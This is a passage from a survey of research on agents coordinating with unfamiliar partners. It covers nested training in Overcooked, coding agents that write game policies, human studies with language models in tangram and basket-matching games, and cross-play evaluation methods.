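The equal weights that Sriraman and colleagues give to conventions are also a guess. Records of human play could provide a better guess, but only if they are varied enough. Strouse and colleagues trained one agent with a model that imitated human players. They had data from only five games per kitchen, and they set some of those games aside to build the human proxy. When paired with that proxy, this agent did worse than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which was trained without human data.

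### Why rigid partners produce followers

An agent trained only with frozen partners that each follow one convention learns to follow, because holding out for a different convention can only lose reward. Strouse and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent is ready to follow a person's lead. But the person may be waiting for the agent to lead, so ConventionPlay, a recent method, trains agents with adaptive partners.

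In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must choose the same recipe out of three. They train agents in levels and freeze each level before starting the next. Level-0 agents each follow a fixed convention. Level-1 agents train with several of these and learn to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent, the one they want, trains with these waiting partners and learns to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and when it led, the partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time.

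Five existing kinds of agent, trained in the usual way, succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners but only 35% to 56% with adaptive ones. They often failed because both cooks waited. Training the same five with adaptive partners raised their success rates to between 68% and 92%. Three of them then did at least as well as NestRL's own network, which reached 82%, so the choice of training partners seems to have mattered more than the design of the agent. The test partners were new, but they came from the same procedure as the training partners, which favours the nested agents.

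When partners could make only some of the recipes, the level-2 agent learned to probe by picking up one ingredient and holding it while watching the partner. If the partner could use that ingredient, it fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 otherwise. The agent succeeded in 77% of episodes overall. After an unsuitable first choice, it switched only 61% of the time, and only 21% of the episodes in which it switched succeeded, so a wrong first probe led to success about 13% of the time.

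Freezing each level also stops the agents from developing a private code together. Pairs that Biswas and colleagues trained simultaneously always succeeded together, but agents from those pairs succeeded only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar partners. Some of these new pairings failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe. The nested agents' success rate fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. In a study with 25 people, NestRL delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for the best competing method.

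### Writing the policy as a program

The best recent results on several coordination benchmarks come from agents that don't train with a population of partners at all. Chirra and colleagues had language models write their policies as ordinary computer code. They call each combination of a model and its programming tools, such as Codex or Claude Code, a coding agent. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a description of the game, the reward and what each player can see, with a template for the program. It gets no advice on strategy (except in one Hanabi condition) and can't see the game's source code or use the internet.
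2. It writes a policy for each player and runs the two together in self-play.
3. It studies the results, revises the code and tests it again, recording the reason for each change.
4. Within two hours, it chooses the version it thinks would do best with a partner that somebody else's agent had written.

The finished program then plays without further help from the language model. Chirra and colleagues repeated the process six times for each model, with fresh sessions and reworded instructions. They then paired programs from different runs.

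The last step is unusual because the model has to maximise its cross-play score but can measure only self-play during a run. The instructions describe the self-play score as a check on basic competence and warn against private conventions. The model therefore has to work out how an unfamiliar partner might interpret its signals.

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners to test its program. Some couldn't interpret the program's two-marker signal, so Claude changed the program to try another signal when a partner seemed confused. It then tested the program with partners that moved at half speed, to make sure the program wouldn't mistake slowness for confusion.

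The results depended on the objective. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, more capable models scored higher in self-play but also lost more in cross-play. A better programmer can devise more elaborate private conventions, so capability alone doesn't make an agent compatible with unfamiliar partners.

### Forming a convention during play

Two layouts in OvercookedV2 require the cooks to form a convention as they play. Only one cook can see which dish to make, and the other has to cook it. They have no built-in way to communicate the recipe, so each must work out what the other's signals mean from what happens next. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The table shows average scores in self-play and inter-seed cross-play.

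| Method | Simple layout, self-play | Simple layout, cross-play | Wide layout, self-play | Wide layout, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |
| GAMMA | 4 | 7 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
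| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

The two population methods scored badly even when paired with copies of themselves, so they had hardly learned the task, let alone how to do it with a stranger. The coding agents scored far higher, though Claude Opus 5 scored 89 points lower in cross-play than in self-play on the wide layout. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 8 and 4 in cross-play on these layouts.

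The code shows how the better programs adapt. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the cook who knows the recipe places a marker and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. This cook reuses markers that worked and tries another if the partner does nothing. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, the program for the other cook treats the change as a correction and can put the unwanted dish aside instead of delivering it.

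A program by Claude Fable 5.1 applies the type-based method to 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates the probability of each after deliveries. Another of Fable's programs lets its partner choose the dish if it has never received a usable signal, by offering an empty plate so that the partner can scoop out the right food.

On all six standard layouts, each of the four models in the table did better in cross-play than the earlier methods that Chirra and colleagues compared. Programs by different models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. The programs' compatibility therefore doesn't depend on habits peculiar to one model, though different models may still share habits because they learned from much of the same text. People share a lot of that background too, so some of these habits may help with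 human partners.

### Inferring hidden colours in Yokai

In Yokai, players privately look at the cards' hidden colours, move cards and give hints. They must arrange the cards so that each colour forms one connected group, and decide when to stop. A move can therefore be a signal. When a partner places two inspected cards side by side, one program by GPT-6 Astra treats this as tentative evidence that the colours match, and then tries to check.

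With nine cards and perfect memory, the coding agents GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.3 and 7.0 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play, the best earlier method. Another coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 4.7. With sixteen cards, Astra and Fable both scored 8.0, while standard self-play training never scored above zero.

In the nine-card game with imperfect memory, Fable scored 6.9 and Astra 6.5. Both beat the average of 5.7 that pairs of people had scored over 25 games. But the programs were playing with other programs, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would play with a person.

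### Had the models seen the answers?

A language model may have read about a benchmark before the test. To check for this, Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six OvercookedV2 layouts, describe the difficulty in each and draw the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any layout or describe its difficulty, although its programs had beaten every earlier method on all six. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model drew a kitchen exactly.

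A model that can't name a layout may still have been trained on text about it. Stronger evidence comes from two new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed. In cross-play, GPT-6 Astra scored 66 and 77 on them, while agents trained by self-play scored 31 and 36. Memorised solutions can't explain those results, though general knowledge of how cooking games work may have helped.

### Conventions supplied in writing

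Many Hanabi players share a written system called the H-group conventions, which is divided into numbered levels. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the documentation for Level 1, including worked examples, and told them that their partners would follow it too.

The conventions add meaning to a hint. Players build up each colour in order. Suppose the red, green and blue piles have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple has reached 2, and Alice tells Bob that the second-oldest card in his hand is a 4. Taken literally, the hint isn't enough for Bob to know whether he can play the card, because a yellow or purple 4 wouldn't fit. Under the H-group rules, the hint also means that he should play the card eventually, and here he can infer that it is a red, green or blue 4. He can therefore play it at once without knowing its colour. If a hint includes the card that Bob would normally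 discard next, it may instead mean that he should keep that card.

The table gives scores out of 25 for two-player Hanabi. The human proxies learned from records of human games. The Will-Hanabi bot, written by the game's community, follows H-group Level 1.

| Policy | Inter-seed cross-play | With human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
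| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, written conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Fable | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Off-belief learning does well with other agents trained the same way and with the human proxies, but it scores only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot. It interprets hints literally, while the bot relies on its partner to infer more from them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the bot even without the documentation. It had probably already learned some of the conventions, since it scored 86% when asked to recall them. The documentation raised its score with the bot to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

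The same documentation lowered Fable's score with the human proxies from 19.34 to 18.17, presumably because those proxies don't follow H-group Level 1 closely. A written convention helps when the partner uses it, but an agent that assumes so without evidence risks over-coordination.

Some moves rarely occur without the conventions. In a finesse, which needs at least three players, a hint about one player's card prompts the player in between to play a different card first, making the hinted card playable. GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse in 0.35% of the possible situations without the documentation and in 43% with it. With the documentation, about a third of the opportunities led to a completed finesse, compared with none without it.

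Following written rules is also difficult for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it was given the documentation. Even the stronger models were better at recalling the rules than applying them. Four models scored 83% to 89% on recall, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples.

### Combining the code with self-play

The coding agents still scored about three points less in Hanabi self-play than the best trained networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long series of hints implies. A recurrent network can learn to do this over billions of steps of practice, but it has no direct way to read a written convention. They therefore trained a network to imitate the code while it practised in self-play. The network minimises

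L = L_SP + 0.2 × L_CE.

L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, which falls as the score rises. L_CE is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the move the code would make. L_CE is zero when q is always 1 and grows as q shrinks.

Equally good conventions earn the same reward in self-play, so a small push towards the code's moves can determine which one the network learns. The weight of 0.2 is small enough that the network can still choose a different move when that move earns enough extra reward.

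In the two-player game, the hybrids scored about 24.3 in self-play, nearly as high as the best trained networks. They also had the highest scores with the human proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot. They scored higher with the bot than it did with a copy of itself, probably because they made fewer mistakes. The hybrids' advantage was smaller with three players and mostly disappeared with more. With five, the hybrid based on Astra scored 20.03 with the bot, while Astra's code alone scored 20.91.

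### Why an earlier study found poor coordination

These results look very different from those of Hayler and colleagues, whose language-model agents did badly in Cat and Dog. In both studies, the agents received an explanation of cross-play and instructions to aim for it, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the difference.

Newer models explain part of the difference. Hayler and colleagues' code agents used models such as GPT-5.2 and had to write a policy in one attempt. When Chirra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a single attempt, it still beat the strongest trained baseline in nine of ten environments. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, wrote programs that did well in OvercookedV2, though it rarely removed the wall in Cat and Dog.

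Revision also helped, especially for models below the very top. On the simple layout that requires forming a convention, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69 in cross-play from a single prompt, 101 on its first attempt with the programming tools, and 155 after revising its program. Revision improved on the first attempt in all 30 comparisons of models and environments. The tools without feedback beat a single prompt in only eight, so testing the program seems to matter more than having somewhere to edit it.

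The tasks also differ. Alice can't recover from a misreading in a single round of Cat and Dog, but an OvercookedV2 game lasts hundreds of steps, and agents can see from a wrong dish that something needs to change. Repetition alone isn't enough, though, since Hayler and colleagues' code agents also did poorly over ten rounds.

The safe action can also carry a smaller relative deduction in OvercookedV2. In some layouts, a cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the partner, for a deduction of 5. If one press covers one dish, an uncertain signal is better only when the partner would read it correctly more than 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% in Cat and Dog. The models studied by Hayler and colleagues were reluctant to accept the deduction for removing the wall, and a smaller relative deduction may make the safe choice easier to see.

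Finally, only the newer coding agents can test a program, see it fail, consider another possible partner and add a response to the program before the real game starts. Chirra and colleagues report no results for Cat and Dog, so it is unclear whether these agents would remove the wall with only one round and no feedback from their partner.

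## Experiments with human partners

Psychologists have studied for decades how two people form a convention, often using tangrams, abstract figures built from a few simple shapes. One player, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out of a set. Tangrams have no standard names, so almost any name works if both players connect it with the same figure.

As a pair plays, its descriptions become shorter and more consistent. A director might begin with "someone standing on one leg with both arms stretched out" and end with "ice skater". In their classic 1986 study of the game, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs argued that partners try to keep their joint effort low by settling for a description that is good enough, which they can then reuse. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) summarises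 a much larger 2020 study by Robert Hawkins and colleagues, in which the meanings of descriptions became stable within each pair but increasingly differed between pairs. A newcomer who knows the figures but not the pair's history may therefore not know which one the pair calls "ice skater".

### People and GPT-5 in the tangram game

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared three kinds of pair: two people, two copies of the language model GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. Each pair played 50 rounds, divided into five blocks that each used the same ten figures once. The players swapped roles after every round. The matcher could not ask questions, but after each round both players saw the figure the director had meant and the one the matcher had picked. Of the 168 students who signed up, 109 finished.

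The researchers also measured how much each description repeated the words the pair had last used for the same figure. They calculated this overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions by the number that appear in either. "Ice skater" and "ice skater facing left" share two of four words, so their overlap is 0.5.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
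|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy by the last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description by the last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Overlap by the last block | 0.43 | about 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions based purely on analogies | 68% | 5% | 24% |

A matcher who guessed at random would be right 10% of the time. The mixed pairs started at almost the same level as the GPT-5 pairs but improved slowly, while the GPT-5 pairs jumped to 86% in the second block. A poor start therefore can't explain why the mixed pairs ended so far behind.

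One likely reason is that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. People mostly compared them to familiar things, whereas GPT-5 relied heavily on geometry. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt. GPT-5's wording also seemed to depend little on whether a person had understood it. When GPT-5 directed a person, it did not reuse significantly more of its words after a description had worked than after it had failed, whereas directors in every other combination of roles did. Successful descriptions can't easily become precedents if a partner is no more likely to repeat them than failed ones.

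People wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people. The researchers had not told them what their partner was, but 83% of those who played with GPT-5 concluded it was an AI. They rated it lower than others rated human partners for being helpful, taking their perspective, using shared history and adapting to them.

It is debatable whether the two copies of GPT-5 formed a convention. Jones and colleagues think they did, because copies that merely described things alike would have succeeded from the start. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) argues that language models can succeed in such games without forming agreements particular to one pair. It tests for such agreements by comparing real pairs with artificial pairs that have no shared history. Both views could be partly right, since two copies may learn from the feedback and still arrive at descriptions that any other two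 copies would have reached.

### Making the model sound more human

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether GPT-5's long descriptions were the whole problem. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on, and compared this "humanlike" prompt with the original one. Of the 142 participants, 39 played with GPT-5 under each prompt and 64 played with another participant.

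With the humanlike prompt, descriptions in mixed pairs were about as short as those in human pairs. Accuracy was also higher than with the original prompt, though only just significantly. Accuracy and overlap remained clearly lower than in human pairs, so message length was not the main obstacle.

People liked the new version better than the original, rating it higher on all four questions, though still lower than human partners. 59% took it for a person, compared with 12% for the original version and 84% for real people. An agent can apparently become more likeable and more convincingly human without becoming nearly as easy to coordinate with as a person.

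The prompt may have worked less well with people because the researchers developed it while two copies of GPT-5 played together. They adjusted it until the descriptions looked human and got shorter at a human rate. With this prompt, the copies were brief and highly accurate with each other. Agents trained by self-play show the same pattern for a similar reason. A game between copies can't show whether a person would see a "leaping dancer" in the same figure. Testing drafts of the prompt with human matchers might have produced a better partner.

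### When the partners can talk

Asking questions might have helped some of these pairs succeed. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the partners could type freely to each other. The director described 12 baskets, and the matcher had to find them in a larger set and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times with the same roles and the same baskets, but in a different order each time. The AI was GPT-5.2, a large vision-language model (LVLM), with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. The 103 people knew that their partner might be an AI, but not whether it was.

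| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in the first round | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | about 90% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the pairs were slightly more accurate than human pairs at first, but their accuracy then fell sharply. GPT-5.2 kept adding new words to its descriptions, and in later rounds it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some human matchers asked questions but gave up, apparently because they had decided their partner couldn't communicate well. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pairs typed far more than any other kind of pair but didn't become more accurate.

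People rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, while GPT-5.2's average ratings were below 3. Matchers who had GPT-5.2 as their director gave only 2.12 when asked whether the collaboration had improved.

These results conflict with those of Jones and colleagues in one respect. Pairs of AIs became less accurate here but more accurate in the tangram game. To find out why, researchers from both teams ran 40 basket-matching sessions between copies of the same model (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). When the prompt asked for messages that were informative but concise, the models stayed wordy. When it explicitly told them to keep shortening their descriptions, GPT-5.2 used 63% fewer words and GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer. By the last round, GPT-5.5 needed fewer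 than three words per basket and was 97.5% accurate.

Accuracy was high with both prompts, perhaps because the models could now see the images from earlier rounds. In the first basket experiment they could see only the current images, so they could read their old descriptions but not check which baskets those referred to. The missing images may explain some of the collapse with human partners too, but this is uncertain because the researchers had also corrected their software in the meantime.

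In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper guides a worker in rebuilding a pattern from puzzle pieces that are hard to tell apart. People adopted labels that GPT-4.1 introduced, such as identifiers for the pieces, but GPT-4.1 didn't adopt their vocabulary. People therefore did most of the adapting, which the researchers think probably took extra mental effort.

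*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) looks at the games in which the helper couldn't see the worker's pieces. When the AI was the worker, it rarely asked for clarification or admitted to being unsure, and the human helpers rarely corrected it. Sometimes the AI repeated the helper's ambiguous description. The helper could easily have taken this for agreement, because a worker who had understood might have said the same thing.

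### Training a model to be brief and understood

Training offers another way to get short descriptions that people understand. Vaduguru and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a fairly small open model, in simulated games between a speaker and a listener:

1. The speaker writes four descriptions of the same image.
2. A listener model guesses which image each description refers to.
3. Training makes the speaker favour the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or failed.

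For example, if "man flying a red kite" and "red kite" both succeed but "kite" fails, the speaker learns to prefer "red kite". Rewarding both success and brevity is necessary. When the researchers rewarded only success, the descriptions didn't get shorter during a game. When they rewarded only brevity and tested the speaker with another AI as the listener, accuracy fell almost to chance.

People then played as listeners, choosing among four images that each came up five times. With photographs, the trained speaker's descriptions became 41% shorter over the game, and success rose by 16%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end, people also responded faster to this speaker than to models that had not learned to be brief.

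Training only the speaker may have helped. The listener model stayed fixed during training, so the two could not develop a private code together. But the test was also easier than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the model was always the speaker and never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed.

Not all people form conventions well either. Some of the human speakers in the same study kept rewording their descriptions and never shortened them, and their listeners took longer to respond.

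### Cooking with people

In action games, partners have to read each other's movements. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of Overcooked to study this. They recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained an agent with that model as its partner. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with either this agent, one trained by self-play, or one trained in a population of other agents.

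The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than the other two agents. It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

The agent trained with a model of human play had a smaller lead over the other agents with people than with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents. The simulated human could not learn during a game. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where cooks can go round clockwise or anticlockwise, the self-play agent usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a cramped kitchen, it always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

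If this is right, a team may score well even when the agent is rigid and its human partner does all the adapting. But Carroll and colleagues describe these observations as speculation, and they did not measure how much each side adapted.

Strouse and colleagues also asked 114 participants which partners they preferred. Each participant played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and earned ten cents for every dish they delivered. After every two games, participants said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

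People delivered significantly more dishes with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the other agents, and they preferred it to each of them. Its lead in deliveries over an agent trained with a model of human play was very clear, but the preference for it over that agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). People also preferred the agent trained with a model of human play to one trained in a population, although the number of dishes they delivered with each did not differ significantly.

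People noticed which partners adapted. One participant called some partners "chaotic" and said "I could not find a way to adapt to them". Another noticed that some partners moved around people, while others got stuck until the person moved out of the way. Records of play fit these comments. In most kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more time moving than the other agents did, which suggests it had fewer collisions. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

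In a more recent experiment, described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. The scores of people paired with an AI agent stayed level. These people tended to deliver the dishes themselves rather than fill the pots, with no visible effect on the score. The agent had learned the game beforehand, so a level score isn't necessarily a failure, but it suggests that the partners gained little from experience with each other.

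### Score and preference in Hanabi

The clearest evidence that score and preference differ comes from Hanabi. Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. One, SmartBot, follows rules written by a programmer. The other learned by Other-Play, the relabelling method. The players didn't know which agent they had, and the researchers varied the order of the agents.

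The team scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the subjective measures and were generally negative about the Other-Play agent. These measures covered trust, reliability, mental workload, and whether player and agent understood each other's intentions. The researchers had expected the opposite, because Other-Play was designed for unfamiliar partners, while SmartBot's strength was playing with copies of itself.

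With only 29 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in score. Participants tended to be experienced players, who may have had firm ideas about what a hint should mean, so beginners might have judged the agents differently. Even so, the difference in preference was consistent enough to take seriously. People may have preferred SmartBot because they could work out why it made its moves, since its rules came from a person's understanding of the game. Other-Play stops an agent from relying on colour labels, but it doesn't reward the agent for making moves that a person can interpret.

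A larger experiment supports the distinction between a team's score and people's preferences. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) first measured properties of Hanabi agents that can be assessed without human players, such as how well the agents play together, and then tested whether they correlated with the preferences of 241 people. The team's score in the game predicted those preferences only weakly.

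Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best liked. They read hints literally, which may make them easier to understand, but the correlation doesn't establish that people liked them for this reason.

Comparing agents only with each other shows which one people like better, but not whether they would rather play with a person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) also compared agents with human partners. Each of its 94 participants played two games of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. The researchers used the results to develop a questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems.

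### How long people play with one agent

Many recent studies give people very little time with each agent. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one game of Overcooked with each of six agents. A game had 200 steps, or 40 seconds at the five steps per second that Strouse and colleagues used. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds, each with a different agent. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), people played 16 rounds, with a new partner in each.

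This design is good for testing whether a person and an agent are compatible from the start, but poor for testing whether they could form a convention. The tangram results show that a short test can mislead. After ten rounds, the pairs of GPT-5 copies were 25 percentage points behind the human pairs, but by the end they were ahead. Because its agent learns from earlier games with the same partner, *CooT* (2025) gave each of its 36 participants eight games with each agent, though these still took only about five minutes per agent.

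What a study can show also depends on the questions it asks participants. After each game, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asked people whether the agent had adapted to them, was consistent, seemed human, got in their way and was frustrating. An agent that always goes clockwise could score high for consistency and low for adapting. Kang and colleagues, who also hid each agent's identity and varied the order, asked people to rate how well they and the agent had coordinated as a team. People could honestly give a high rating even if they had done all the adapting.

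Experiments with robots take more time and equipment, so they often have few participants. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews 77 reports on people and agents that learn from or adapt to each other, and several of the experiments it lists had ten participants or fewer. The joystick experiment with 51 people and the online table-carrying experiment with 151 are therefore fairly large for this field.

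### What simulated partners leave out

People may behave differently if they think their partner is a machine. The longer descriptions that people wrote for GPT-5 fit this idea but don't establish it, because GPT-5's own messages were long and confusing. People might have written the same way to a human partner who sent messages like that.

Comparing the people who thought GPT-5 was human with those who thought it was an AI wouldn't settle the question either, because a game going badly is itself a reason to suspect that the partner is an AI. A better test would be to give everyone the same agent and tell a random half that it was a person.

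People also get tired, lose interest or leave. Varying the order in which people play with the agents stops any one agent from always getting the most tired players, but it doesn't correct for players who drop out. In the first tangram experiment, 59 of the 168 students didn't finish, some because they or their partner had disconnected. If people with difficult partners are more likely to leave, the results make those partners look better than they are.

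For example, suppose half the people who play with an agent understand it and score 90, while the other half don't and score 50. The average is 70. If half of the second group leave and the researchers exclude them, the average rises to about 77.

Researchers may also exclude people who stay but do very little. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) tested a language-model agent in Overcooked and excluded 3 of its 71 participants for missing data or passive play. Excluding passive players is reasonable if they weren't trying. But some may stop contributing because the agent keeps getting in their way, and then their passivity is a result worth reporting.

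The possibility of losing the partner also changes when an agent should test a convention. Take the repeated game of Cat and Dog, in which Alice tries a code at even odds and corrects it if Bob misreads it. Suppose now that after a miss Bob gives up with probability h, so that the pair earns nothing more, and that he never gives up if Alice always reveals the animal. With N rounds in all, testing has the higher expected reward when

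h < 1 − 1/(N − 1).

In a three-round game, testing a convention is worthwhile only if Bob is less than 50% likely to give up. In a ten-round game, that threshold rises to about 89%. An agent that expects a long partnership can therefore reasonably try a convention even with a fairly impatient person, but one that expects only a few rounds should know how that person is likely to react to a mistake.

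## Evaluating how an agent handles an unfamiliar partner

A cross-play matrix gives the score for every pairing in a group of agents. Suppose four agents learned by self-play, in separate training runs, to pass another agent in a corridor. Two learned to keep right and two to keep left. A fifth agent always stops against the wall until the other has passed. A pair scores 1 if they pass without stopping, 0.7 if one stops to wait, and 0 if they never get past each other, as happens when both wait.

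| | Right 1 | Right 2 | Left 1 | Left 2 | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Left 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Waits | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the self-play scores. All four trained agents score a perfect 1 in self-play, but each averages only 0.425 in cross-play, when paired with the other agents. The agent that waits has the worst self-play score and the best cross-play score, so a designer who looked only at self-play would reject it.

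The matrix also shows why the trained agents fail. None of their pairings scores close to 0.425. The blocks of ones and zeros show that the agents fall into two groups, each with its own convention.

### What inter-seed cross-play can show

If one method produced all four trained agents, their inter-seed cross-play score is the average score over all pairings of two different agents, excluding each agent's pairing with itself. Each agent is compatible with one of the other three, so the score is 1/3.

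Chirra and colleagues call a high score necessary because a method is unlikely to produce agents that work reliably with strangers if its own agents can't work together. In the corridor, a designer who picks one of the four agents at random has a 50% chance of picking one that blocks a given person.

However, agents that wait would score 0 with one another but 0.7 with any person who keeps walking. Agents that always follow their partner's lead can have the same problem. If agents score low with one another, that is a good reason to look at how they fail, but it doesn't prove they would fail with people.

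A high score in inter-seed cross-play is not enough to show that an agent can handle an unfamiliar partner, because agents trained with different seeds may all share the same unhelpful habit. In Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi tests, agents trained with a large entropy reward did very well in inter-seed cross-play, but they scored 11.64 out of 25 with human proxies, compared with 13.60 for ordinary self-play agents. That difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that becoming compatible with each other made the agents more compatible with people. They scored only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

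### Failures that have nothing to do with conventions

Agents can also fail in cross-play without having incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* illustrates this with a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb on Bob's side. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. The players need no convention, yet self-play agents failed with unfamiliar partners because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

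To see whether the original Overcooked had the same problem, the researchers trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen. They trained another ten, but occasionally let these agents play with one another, saved every tenth state of those games, and started later training episodes from those states. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training, self-play | Ordinary training, cross-play | With saved states, self-play | With saved states, cross-play |
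|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination, training from unfamiliar states nearly closed the gap. The researchers conclude that the original game mostly tests whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination with strangers.

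The conclusion is less certain for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. Cooks can go around that kitchen in either direction, which is a real choice of convention. All ten agents also drew on the same pool of saved states, so their training was not fully independent.

Even so, the criticism applies to many of the experiments with human cooks, because they used these kitchens. When a person left plates on several counters, some published agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. An agent may score well with people simply because it doesn't get stuck like this.

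### Kitchens that require a convention

OvercookedV2 makes coordination harder by limiting how far each cook can see and by showing the recipe to only one of them. It has three kinds of layout, with two kitchens of each kind:

- In the grounded layouts, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other, for a deduction. This is a longer version of Cat and Dog.
- The test-time layouts have no such button. These are the two in which the cooks have to work out a code from the results of their deliveries.
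- In the demo layouts, there is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can put an ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to infer the rest.

The test-time layouts come closest to the problem of an unknown convention, because no fixed policy can succeed with every unfamiliar partner. Practice from saved states did little to solve them. It raised the cross-play score from −81 to −55 in the simpler layout and from −30 to −12 in the wider one. It helped much more in the simpler demo layout, where the score rose from 36 to 112, so that layout still seems to test familiarity as well as coordination. Coding agents have since done well on all six layouts.

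### Choosing the test partners

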